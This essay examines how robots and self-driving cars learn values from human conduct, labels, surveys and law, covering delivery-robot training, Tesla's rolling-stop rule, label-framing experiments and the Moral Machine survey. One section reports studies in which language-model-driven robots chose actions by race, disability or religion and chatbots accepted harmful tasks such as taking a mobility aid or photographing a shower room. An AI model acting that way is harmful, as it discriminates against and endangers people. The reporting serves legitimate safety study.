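# Training Robots on Society's Choices: Values, Consent and Who Decides

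## What it means to train a machine on society's choices

Training a machine on society's choices means basing its behaviour on records of what people do, what they say should be done, or what they have decided together by law or vote. These machines work among people, and include self-driving cars, robots that deliver takeaways along the pavement or help in care homes, and software that allocates scarce resources. All of them make decisions that engineering alone does not settle, such as how close to pass a pedestrian or who has to wait. The techniques come from machine learning, but the arguments over whether to use them this way come mostly from moral and political philosophy, and many predate computers.

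The best-known case is a driverless car whose brakes have failed and which must hit somebody, though few cars will ever be in that situation. A delivery robot on a crowded pavement faces small versions of the same problem all day, and is the easier example to start with.

### How a machine learns from examples

An ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote, whereas a program that learns starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, which its makers tune using examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the program should produce, such as "pedestrian". The program produces an answer, a formula measures how far it is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many such adjustments, the engineers test the program on new examples to check that it has learned a pattern and not just memorised the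 answers.

That loop measures success only by whether the program's answers match the labels. If someone has labeled every wheelchair in the photographs as a bicycle, the program will learn to call wheelchairs bicycles and will score very well for doing so.

A label can also be an action. In imitation learning, the machine learns to act as people did in recordings of similar situations. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Alignment*, used this method on a real delivery robot. Human operators steered 281 robots by remote control along the pavements of different cities, and the team kept 300 hours of video with the steering. The program receives 11 consecutive video frames and has to predict the robot's path over the next four seconds. The label is the path the operator took.

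A well-known weakness of imitation is that small errors compound. The robot drifts slightly from where an operator would have been, sees a view that no operator saw, chooses a poor action and drifts further.

The other main method starts from comparisons. Show people two outcomes, ask which is better, and fit a formula that predicts their answers. That formula is a preference model. In a common version every outcome gets a score *s*, and the predicted chance that a person picks A over B is

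1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives about 88. Because the scores depend on features of the outcome, such as the distance to the nearest person or the delay to the delivery, the formula also covers pairs that nobody has compared. A machine can then choose the option with the highest score. People can teach a robot this way without knowing how to steer it, because they only have to recognise the better of two manoeuvres, though both may be bad.

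After the imitation stage, He and colleagues trained the robot's controller directly on comparisons, using the same S-shaped formula but no separate preference model. An operator watched the robot and took over whenever it was about to do something unsafe or inconsiderate. Each takeover paired the operator's correction with the path the robot had planned, and training made the robot favour the correction.

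On real pavements, the share of the distance driven under human control fell from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent. The routes totalled only about 2.8 kilometres, so if each version drove them once, the difference is about 22 metres. The simulator provided more data, with 300 trials for each method. In those trials, the robot completed 42 per cent of its runs after imitation alone and 55 per cent after the comparison stage. With a rival method that only imitated the same quantity of corrections, it completed 31 per cent.

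This result is weaker evidence for comparisons than it looks, because the simulated corrections came from path-planning software, not people. The success rate also dropped to 29 per cent when the researchers removed the part of the training that keeps the new controller close to the old one. The improved robot hit things less often but left the pavement in 14 per cent of runs, up from 1 per cent, and the success rate doesn't show whether that is a good trade.

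### Conduct, judgements and collective decisions

Suppose a delivery robot comes out of a side street at half past five and meets a crowd heading for the station. The only gap is about as wide as the robot, and a man with a walking stick is moving toward it too. The firm that runs the robot wants it to do what society would choose, and there are three places the firm can look to find out what that is.

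A delivery robot deciding whether to push past someone on a pavement could follow people's conduct, their judgements or their collective decisions. If cameras show commuters turning a shoulder and pushing past, a robot that imitates them will take the gap. If most of those same commuters say in a questionnaire that one should wait and let the other person through, a robot with a preference model fitted to their answers will stop. If the council has passed a bylaw that only caps delivery robots at six miles an hour, the robot may either wait or push in at walking pace.

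All three records are accurate, and the commuters are not necessarily hypocrites, since someone late for a train can push past others and sincerely believe it was wrong. The footage also doesn't fit the robot very well. A commuter who brushes against a stranger is soft and can apologise, whereas one municipal code, *Chapter 19.29*, allows a delivery robot to weigh almost 120 pounds empty.

Social scientists have long distinguished conduct from judgement. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), a paper on machines that learn norms from conversation, uses their terms. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what people approve or disapprove of. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's version, which appears in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), is based on expectations. Someone who follows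 a fashion expects others to dress that way, while someone who joins the back of a queue expects others to queue and also believes that they think people should. A camera can record the queue but not these expectations and beliefs. As *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) notes, a learner can pick up statistical regularities directly by watching, but how people get from those to norms of approval is a separate research question.

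The gap between conduct and judgement also appears in real driving data. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Waymo, the driverless-car company, gathered 4,021 twenty-second stretches of driving around rare events, such as a cyclist losing control or furniture in the road. At critical moments in these stretches, trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. A driving program could then get two scores, one for staying close to the path the car took and one for staying close to paths the raters liked.

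Across 19 entries, the two marks agreed only mildly. The program WayNet was among the best on the first mark and below most of the others on the second, while HMVLM did roughly the reverse. Some of the disagreement has an innocent explanation, since there is often more than one good way past a sofa and the first mark penalises every way but one. The recordings also mix human driving with automated driving. Still, a developer who picked a program for its likeness to the recordings would often have picked a different one from a developer who went by the raters.

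Collective decisions bind people who disagree with them, and a specific person or body has the power to change them. They also vary from town to town far more than manners do. *Chapter 19.29* includes a top speed of six miles an hour in its definition of a delivery robot, while the D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* allows ten. Miami-Dade County in Florida was due to vote in November 2026 on a limit of eight, with six in busy pedestrian areas and a report to the commissioners after a year, according to WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026).

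Judgements about how robots behave sometimes become rules. In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, Chicago resident John Roberts describes having to dodge a robot while out walking with his family. The petition he started to suspend the robots drew around 4,400 signatures, but it is still a judgement by the people who chose to sign. In Coral Gables, near Miami, vice-mayor Rhonda Anderson complained that the robots keep to the middle of the pavement and do not make way for disabled people. In June 2026 the city commission voted unanimously to limit the robots to 11 kilometres an hour and require them always to yield to pedestrians, as Infobae reported in *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery* (2026).

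Under a rule like that, the imaginary robot has to let the man with the stick go first, but the rule does not specify how near the robot may wait or what it should do if the crowd never thins. The District of Columbia forbids robots to interfere with pedestrian traffic, but someone still has to decide what counts as interfering. Learned behaviour tends to fill these gaps, whether or not anybody planned it.

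### Why researchers turned to society

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that no moral theory commands enough agreement to settle how a robot should behave. If one did, programmers could try to implement it without consulting commuters. A robot built to maximise total welfare might take the gap if enough people were waiting for their dinners, while a robot built to respect rights of way would not. A robot's makers have no neutral way to choose between these designs.

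One way round the difficulty has been to settle for an approximation "as agreed upon by society". The phrase comes from a narrower problem. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted to stop lenders, advertisers and universities from discriminating, and their principle was that a system should treat similar people similarly. Write d(x, y) for the distance between two applicants, running from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who are wholly unlike. Write M(x) for the probabilities with which the system assigns x to each outcome. The rule is then

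D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. If two people stand 0.1 apart and one has a 60 per cent chance of seeing a certain credit-card offer, the other's chance must fall between 50 and 70 per cent.

The method depends on d, the measure of how similar two people are, which the mathematics does not supply. Ideally d would capture people's true similarity, but Dwork and colleagues wrote that where nobody knows this, it may reflect the best approximation that society has agreed on. They wanted d to be public and open to constant refinement, and expected that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it.

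Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied the phrase to driverless cars and changed its meaning. The 2011 paper used it for a measure of similarity, whereas the later paper uses it for ethical principles in general and replaces "may" with "must". In the later paper, society's agreement comes from individual people's answers to dilemmas, which a program learns and then combines by a voting rule when the law has not settled the case. The phrase therefore means something close to a collective decision in the first paper and a pool of judgements in the second. Anyone who says that a machine follows "what society has agreed" should be ready to say which of the two they mean.

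### Writing the principles in

The alternative is to put explicit moral principles into the machine, an approach called machine ethics. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a social media moderation program deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The program first lists what matters morally about each option: the picture shows a naked child, it documents the horrors of war, it has historical importance, and the woman it depicts is still alive. It weighs these to give each option a score, perhaps 3 for removing the picture and 4 for leaving it up. A further rule sorts the options into permitted and forbidden. If any score above zero is permitted, both options pass, and the program leaves the picture up because that option scores higher.

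People can inspect every step of a hand-written rule. A critic can point to the 3 and ask who chose it. But someone has to choose each number and foresee each case. A pavement robot with the rule "stop whenever a person is within a metre and a half" will stay stuck outside a crowded station until the crowd clears. Its makers can add an exception for crowds, then another for crowds with children in them, and keep adding more. A robot that learned from human operators copes better with the crowd because the operators coped, but no line in its program explains why it let one person through and cut in front of another.

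Baum and Slavkovik argue that learning from people does not remove the moral choices. Designers still decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and those decisions are harder to spot in a trained model than in a written rule. This seems right, but the approach may still help, because people who cannot agree on what the robot should do may be able to agree on who should have a say.

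In practice the two approaches mix. Waymo's raters exercise judgement, but they use a scoring sheet that somebody wrote. The fairness rule of Dwork and colleagues is a written principle that leaves a central part for society to decide.

### Four questions

The data used to train such a machine contains value judgements, claims that something is better, worse, permitted or forbidden, as well as facts about kerbs and lamp posts. The operators who steer delivery robots have habits, and perhaps a schedule to keep, and these shape the choices recorded in the data. Whoever wrote Waymo's scoring sheet decided that a needless stop is half as bad as breaking the law.

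Another question is whether the data has normative authority, meaning the standing to settle what a machine ought to do. Commuters push past each other, but it takes a further argument to show that a robot has a reason to do the same.

Consent is another issue. The customer who orders dinner has at least agreed to something. The man with the walking stick is a bystander, exposed to the robot's decisions without owning or using it, and the commuters on the camera footage may not know that they are helping to train a robot. When delivery robots appeared in Glendale, California, the councillor Ardy Kassakhian complained to MyJoyOnline that "no one asked us for permission to use the sidewalks".

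The last question is who decides. It could be the firm that makes the robot, the customers who pay for it, or the public, through a procedure that gives everyone affected a fair say. The public can also act through more than one body, such as a city and a state. Coral Gables could make the robots slow down and yield, but Infobae reported that Florida law does not let the city ban them or limit their number.

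## How training data carries value judgements

By the time a council votes on how delivery robots should behave, the people who assembled the training data have already settled much of the question. They pick recordings, discard bad ones, write instructions for labellers and choose a formula for counting mistakes. Each task requires them to treat some behaviour as better than other behaviour, or some mistakes as worse than others, and the robot learns these judgements along with everything else. Few of them would describe their work as deciding how robots should behave, and most of it looks routine.

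### Where the values get in

Training data carries the value judgements of the people whose conduct it records. Tesla, the electric-car maker, trains its driving software on video from its customers' cars. That video records how Tesla drivers behave, and everybody else on the road appears only as something to steer around. If Tesla drivers give cyclists less room than cyclists would like, the software learns the drivers' idea of enough room.

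Somebody then decides which recordings to keep. Walter Isaacson's biography of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), describes human graders, many of them in Buffalo, New York, who watched customers' videos and marked how well the driver had coped. Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained on those clips. That standard is sensible, but it favours the passenger's view, because passengers rate Uber drivers and pedestrians don't.

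Designers also choose which features of a situation the data describes. If a delivery robot's data covers only the distance and speed of passers-by, the robot can't learn to give a man with a walking stick extra room, because the data doesn't distinguish him from anyone else who walks slowly. But more features are not always better. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier project in which a robot kept different distances from people depending on their assumed cultural preferences. Someone had to decide that a person's assumed culture was a good reason for the robot to stand closer or further away.

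Training data also depends on which question labellers answer. "Is this dog large?" is a different question from "Does this dog break the building's rule against large dogs?", but many people who build datasets have treated them as the same.

Finally, training has to put a weight on each kind of error. Suppose a robot's camera gives a probability *p* that the shape ahead is a person. Stopping for a shadow has a cost *a*, and failing to stop for a person has a cost *b*. The robot should stop when the expected cost of carrying on, *p* × *b*, is greater than the expected cost of stopping, (1 − *p*) × *a*. That works out as

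p > a / (a + b).

If hitting someone is only as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot stops when it is more than 50 per cent sure that it sees a person. If hitting someone is 99 times as bad, it stops when it is more than 1 per cent sure. Somebody has to choose this ratio because photographs don't supply it, and treating the two mistakes as equally bad is also a choice.

### Judging facts and judging rules

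The question labellers are asked has the best experiment behind it of any item on this list, though it seems the most innocent. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes of conduct based on real ones. Each code had three features, and having any one of them counted as a violation.

| Setting | Items | What breaks the code |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photographs of outfits, under an office or school dress code | A lot of bare skin; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
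| Meal | Photographs of food, under a school meal policy | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet | Photographs of dogs, under an apartment building's pet code | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive look |
| Comment | Posts from online discussions, under a forum's guidelines | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender and the like; threats; obscenity |

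Each setting had 2,000 items. For every item, 20 people who had not heard about any rule answered three factual questions, such as whether the dog was large. If a labeller said yes to any of the three, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Since the rule covers only those three features, the two procedures should give the same result.

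The two kinds of question gave different results in all four settings. On average, a larger share of labellers gave answers that amounted to a violation when asked the factual questions. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. With a 20-point difference, if 12 out of 20 people describe a lunch in terms that break the policy, only 8 out of 20 will say that it breaks the policy when asked directly.

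The averages include many easy cases, such as a man in a suit, on which nobody disagrees. When items were tested individually, the difference was statistically significant for only 3.5 per cent of the comments but for 37.8 per cent of the meals. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the factual labellers disagreed with the rest, the share was 63 per cent.

The gap remained when the researchers asked a further group the factual questions with a hint about the setting, for instance that the clothes might be for an office or school. The hint tested whether people who had read the rule answered differently because they knew more about the context, since "a lot of bare skin" means something different at the office than at a party. For meals and dogs, the hint made no significant difference to the factual answers. It also made little difference whether the rule group judged "compliance" or "violation",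 or whether they assessed the facts before or after giving their verdict.

Some of the gap may arise simply because the factual procedure gives each labeller three chances to say yes. If a labeller has a 20 per cent chance of saying yes to each question about a borderline dog, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since people in the rule group also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

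Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly finding a violation could lead to a dog's owner losing their home, which is far worse than wrongly describing the dog as large. The formula for the robot's brakes applies here too. If both errors are equally bad, a labeller should find a violation when they think it is more than 50 per cent likely. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. The experiment didn't measure how bad people thought each error was, so this explanation is a guess about their reasons. It does fit the direction of the gap and the fact that the gap was usually widest on the close calls.

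The researchers then trained ordinary image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts on new items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. They predicted more violations because the factual labels marked more, and the label "large" doesn't record that the same labeller would have let the dog stay. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

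Those models were small even for 2023, and the comment results varied a lot between training runs. The labellers lived in the United States or Canada and were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers also picked items with at least one arguable feature, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random sample of photographs. But the gap in the labels came from people, so a bigger model trained on the factual labels would only reproduce their harshness more accurately.

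A firm that trains pavement robots to obey the District of Columbia's ban on interfering with pedestrians could easily make the same mistake by asking labellers whether a robot is in somebody's way and treating every yes as a breach. The resulting robot may be more timid than those labellers would have asked for.

### The stop sign

In the United States, drivers must stop completely at an all-way stop, but many slow down, look around and roll through. Tesla has dealt with this habit twice, first in code its engineers wrote and later in software that learned from video of people driving.

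The written version arrived in October 2020 with an update to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which needs a human driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, describes a function called "rolling stop". It let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour if seven conditions held:

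1. The "rolling stop" function was on in the car's settings, an early case of leaving driving style to the buyer.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

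This list is a fairly careful description of when a considerate driver rolls through a stop sign. It also contains a value judgement, that saving a few seconds is worth a small extra risk, and anyone who read the list could object to it. NHTSA met Tesla about the function on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function, and the recall switched it off with a software update.

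In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving, and the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections again included not stopping completely (Fortune, 2023).

Tesla was meanwhile replacing the written rules with imitation of human drivers. Musk broadcast a test drive of the new version in August 2023 and said that it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that the car slowed at one stop sign, drove over the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, said that only 0.5 per cent of people in Tesla's data actually stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

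Customers began to receive Tesla's FSD Version 12 in January 2024, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024). In release notes quoted by Teslarati, Tesla said that a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets.

The 0.5 per cent figure is Tesla's own, and any such count depends on whether a "stop" means the wheels are still for an instant or for a second or two. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, 95 drivers in 100 would still roll through, and a car that imitated the typical driver would break the law at nearly every sign.

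Suppose the figure is right, and one clip in 200 shows a full stop. Engineers who want to correct the habit could give more weight to the clips in which people stop. For those clips to make up even half of what the network learns from, each would have to count 199 times as much as a clip of somebody rolling through. The car would then have learned to stop from a few unusually law-abiding drivers, because a regulator insisted on the law, and it would be hard to say that it learned this from society's conduct.

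The five-star standard wouldn't necessarily have helped, since a passenger may well prefer a smooth roll to a full stop.

There is a case for letting a car copy people who break rules. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* describes an early demonstration in which a Tesla engineer, Dhaval Shroff, showed Musk a car getting past rubbish bins, debris and upturned traffic cones, breaking some rules where it had to. A car that never crosses a line in the road would get stuck behind a fallen bin, much as a rule-bound delivery robot gets stuck outside a crowded station.

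The video shows a driver going round a bin and a driver rolling through a stop sign, both simply as things people do. Somebody has to mark the first as good driving and the second as a bad habit. Teslarati reported that a federal study was then examining whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate people who creep at stop signs.

Imitation may not explain everything that has gone wrong since. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, covering 2.9 million vehicles (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). By December the regulator had 62 complaints. Tesla has argued that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to take over. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists running red lights, driving into opposing lanes, and going straight on from turn-only lanes, but doesn't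 single out rolling stops.

Few people drive into oncoming traffic out of habit, so in many of these cases the system seems more likely to have misread the road than to have copied human drivers too closely. The letter also covers every version of the software, including those with written rules. The red-light investigation was still open in March 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026).

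In October 2026, NHTSA took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools, much as a human driver might. The allegation, recorded in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), so far rests on three links to video footage, and the agency has yet to decide whether to investigate.

The way an outsider can find the value judgement has changed. In 2022 the regulator could get a list of seven conditions because somebody had written them. When nobody has written the rule down, investigators have to work it out from what the cars did. In 2025 the regulator did ask Tesla to explain how its system worked, but much of its letter is a request for video, vehicle logs and, for each crash, a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation.

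### Robots run by language models

Tesla chose its training clips, but some robots now rely on text that hardly anybody wrote with robots in mind. They take orders in ordinary speech and use a language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text, to pick the next action. Azeem and colleagues summarise an earlier study, led by Andrew Hundt, of a robot that used a model trained on images and text. The robot picked out pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of other people, and chose women as "doctors" less often than men.

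Other researchers have tested language models on the crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. The 2024 paper tested them on more ordinary tasks. A robot has a fixed list of actions, and the prompt describes the situation. The model calculates how likely each action is to be the next words of the text, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. In one prompt, a robot needed help with a heavy box and had to choose between two people. The researchers changed only the words describing the people, and averaged the results over both orders of mentioning them.

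With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the probability of asking the non-disabled person for help with the box was on average 0.98 higher than the probability of asking the disabled person. For cooking dinner the difference was 0.67, although many of the disabilities on the list, such as deafness, don't stop anyone from cooking. The same model predicted that a "Gypsy" would have a dirty room but not that a "Romani" person would, so a cleaning robot's behaviour would depend on whether a slur or a neutral name was used for the same people. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave Palestinians, Muslims and Middle-Eastern people a probability of at least 0.7 of being a high security risk.

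The bias didn't always run against minorities. As rescue robots, both models tended to put white and able-bodied people last. Mistral gave most household and office tasks to the less powerful group, while GPT-3.5 followed a more mixed pattern. The tests show that a word about someone's identity could change a robot's action when it should not have.

Designers have some control over this, because the researchers put those words into the prompt on purpose. A robot that never receives a customer's religion can't use it in this way. But customers mention things about themselves, and Azeem and colleagues found that more specific descriptions could make the discrimination worse. "Trans woman" triggered an association with dirt that "woman" did not. A firm that lets people describe themselves accurately, even out of consideration, may therefore give the model more to discriminate on.

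In a second experiment, the researchers gave four chatbots available in December 2023 a list of robot tasks, 31 of them harmful. HuggingChat rated 10 of the harmful tasks acceptable, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Copilot 1. The only harmful task all four accepted was taking away someone's mobility aid without permission. All four rejected a task called "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

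The paper also counts it as a failure when a model rates a harmful task as feasible, which raises the totals to between 4 for Copilot and 17 for ChatGPT. These figures are less convincing because in that version of the test the models only had to rate how difficult each task was, and stealing somebody's credit cards is feasible. Treating that answer as approval confuses a statement of fact with a value judgement, a mistake similar to the one in the dog labels.

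When the prompt asked whether each task was acceptable as well as how hard it was, wrong decisions fell from about a fifth of all tasks to about an eighth. The researchers ran each version of the prompt only once per model, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that what is asked affects the answers of language models as well as those of people on Mechanical Turk.

Azeem and colleagues call a model unsafe for general use on robots if it fails even once, and compare it to a critical aircraft part that breaks in an early test. This is a reasonable standard for a machine strong enough to carry off a wheelchair, though it doesn't measure how often a robot would fail. The models all date from 2023 and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the counts are out of date. The shower-room case is still a good test for any new model, because a person with bad intentions is unlikely to name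 the crime when instructing a robot.

### Could careful collection make the data neutral?

One could reply that these are examples of sloppy data, and that the values should disappear if developers record a representative set of people, remove the slurs, train the labellers properly and have them report only what they see. According to the University of Toronto's announcement of the labelling experiment, much of the scholarship presumes that value-neutral observations are the best basis for teaching machines human norms.

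Careful data collection fixes some problems. If a program confuses wheelchairs with bicycles, better labels will correct the error. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which the software that robots use to detect people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. Adding more pictures of the people it misses is an obvious first step, and people don't need a theory of justice to agree that a robot should detect a child.

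More accurate data would not settle how a car should treat a stop sign. Perfect recordings of every driver in the country would show, even more exactly than Tesla's do, that people roll through. An engineer would still have to choose between keeping the recordings as they are, which produces a car that rolls, and favouring the drivers who stop, which produces a car that stops.

A better version of the objection separates facts from values. Labellers supply neutral facts, and a publicly readable written rule determines the verdicts. This approach is attractive, and Balagopalan and colleagues tested something very close to it with their factual questions. It produced harsher verdicts than people gave when they judged the cases themselves. The gap was widest for school lunches and dogs, where bias against any protected group of people was hardly at stake, so prejudice doesn't explain it. For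 the same reason, the researchers conclude that removing bias from the data won't be enough to make a machine apply a rule as people would.

A defender could argue that the labellers are at fault, and that a machine that applies a rule against large dogs impartially is perhaps better than a soft-hearted neighbour. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is correct, but they point out that courts don't usually make juries report their findings of fact before the verdict, and that many official decisions come without reasons until somebody challenges them. If people intend a rule to be applied leniently in doubtful cases, a machine without that leniency is enforcing a different rule.

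The defender is right that consistency has value, and replacing the vague words is an honest way to get it. People disagree about what counts as "high sugar", but if a school sets its limit at 15 grams a serving, any laboratory can check the labels, and parents who dislike the policy can argue about why the limit is 15 and not 20.

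## What people say machines should do: the Moral Machine experiment

Researchers have to infer people's standards from driving videos and labels, but they can ask about them directly in a survey. The largest survey about machines ran on the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, where the public chose whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

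### How the survey worked

In every dilemma, the brakes of a driverless car have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills everyone in one group. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. The website had no option to stop safely, because the researchers wanted people to face the hard choice.

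Each session consisted of 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other twelve tested six factors, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number of lives, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. In those twelve, the website also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine factors give about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

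A single answer reveals little about why someone chose it. Someone who saves the family in the car may want to protect the boy, or may think that people who cross on red have accepted the risk. But the website mixed the factors at random, so elderly pedestrians crossed on red about as often as young ones did. Over millions of decisions, the effects of the other factors cancel out, and the researchers could estimate the effect of age alone.

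They called the result the average marginal component effect. For age it is

P(saving a group | it is the younger one) − P(saving a group | it is the older one),

averaged over all the other factors. The answer was 0.49. Every age dilemma has one younger and one older group, and exactly one of them survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They must therefore be 0.745 and 0.255, which means that people saved the younger group about three times out of four. In general, an effect of *e* means that people made that choice in a share (1 + *e*)/2 of cases. Zero is as good as a coin toss, and 1 means that everybody made the same choice every time.

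An effect of 0.49 doesn't reveal whether three-quarters of people always save the young or whether everybody does so three-quarters of the time.

### What people chose

The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Next came a moderate preference for pedestrians who crossed legally, followed by preferences for people of higher status, fit people and women. People saved the women in only about 55 per cent of choices between women and men. They slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, and they let the car stay on course about 53 per cent of the time.

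The experiment tested "status" by comparing executives with homeless people. Awad and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse valuing some people above others and were only measuring whether the public did. Participants were 15 percentage points more likely to save a girl than an ordinary adult. Babies ranked higher still, while criminals ranked below dogs but above cats.

The respondents' own age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference. Men and women both preferred to save women, for example, though women did so more strongly. Nationality mattered more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, compared their nine effects, and grouped the countries that resembled each other. Three clusters came out:

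- A Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French links.

The clusters differed mostly in how much weight they gave each factor. The preferences for saving the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets, and stronger preferences for saving women and fit people. All three clusters gave about the same weight to whether people were crossing legally.

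Some national differences correlated with social conditions. People in countries with a wider gap between rich and poor more strongly preferred to save the executive over the homeless person, and people in countries with a weaker rule of law were more forgiving of jaywalkers. A carmaker that trained its cars on local answers would therefore give homeless people the least protection in the countries where they are already worst off relative to everyone else.

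### Who answered

The participants were self-selected. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and 27 per cent of those who gave their details were women. Some countries in the comparison had just over 100 respondents, while the largest national sample had 448,125. If 101 people each completed one session, their country's figure for age would be based on 202 choices.

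Awad and colleagues admitted this and offered two reassurances. When they reweighted the American answers to match the US population in age, sex, income and education, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small effect for passengers and pedestrians. The country clusters also resembled cultural groupings that other researchers had found by other means, which would be odd if the data were mostly noise.

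Reweighting helps correct for the overrepresentation of young men, but not for an interest in driverless cars or other traits that make people want to play the game. Awad and colleagues suggested that their sample was close to the people likely to buy such cars early. That may be useful to a carmaker, but it is a concern for bystanders, who share the road with those buyers and had less say in the survey. The researchers told policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what society prefers.

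### When equal treatment is an option

The website made people choose between a man and a woman even if they thought the car should ignore sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what happens when people can say so. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble the two populations. One group had to pick whom the car should save, while the other could also choose to treat the two lives equally.

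When respondents had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent said the car should save women, but 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment when that was an option. About 80 per cent wanted children and elderly people to be treated equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The forced answers favour the same side as the Moral Machine's, but by a much larger majority: 87.7 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent. A likely reason is that Bigman and Gray asked about sex alone. People who have no other information and cannot decline to answer may choose based on the only difference they are given, so a large majority can form even when hardly anyone has a strong preference.

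Bigman and Gray asked readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The results might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They argued that the same reasoning applies to sex, age and status. In a further study, 89.9 per cent of participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered who the people were.

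In their published reply, Awad and colleagues accepted that the method affects the answers, but pointed to a difference in how the options were worded. The first two specified whom the car would kill, while the third described treating lives equally and didn't mention killing. It could have described, just as accurately, a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had run a second study with a more neutral third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Support for treating the sexes equally was still 92.6 per cent, but 53.1 per cent now preferred to save people crossing legally over people crossing illegally.

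Awad and colleagues also argued that people who believed age should not count could have ignored it. If millions had done so, the effect for age would have been near zero.

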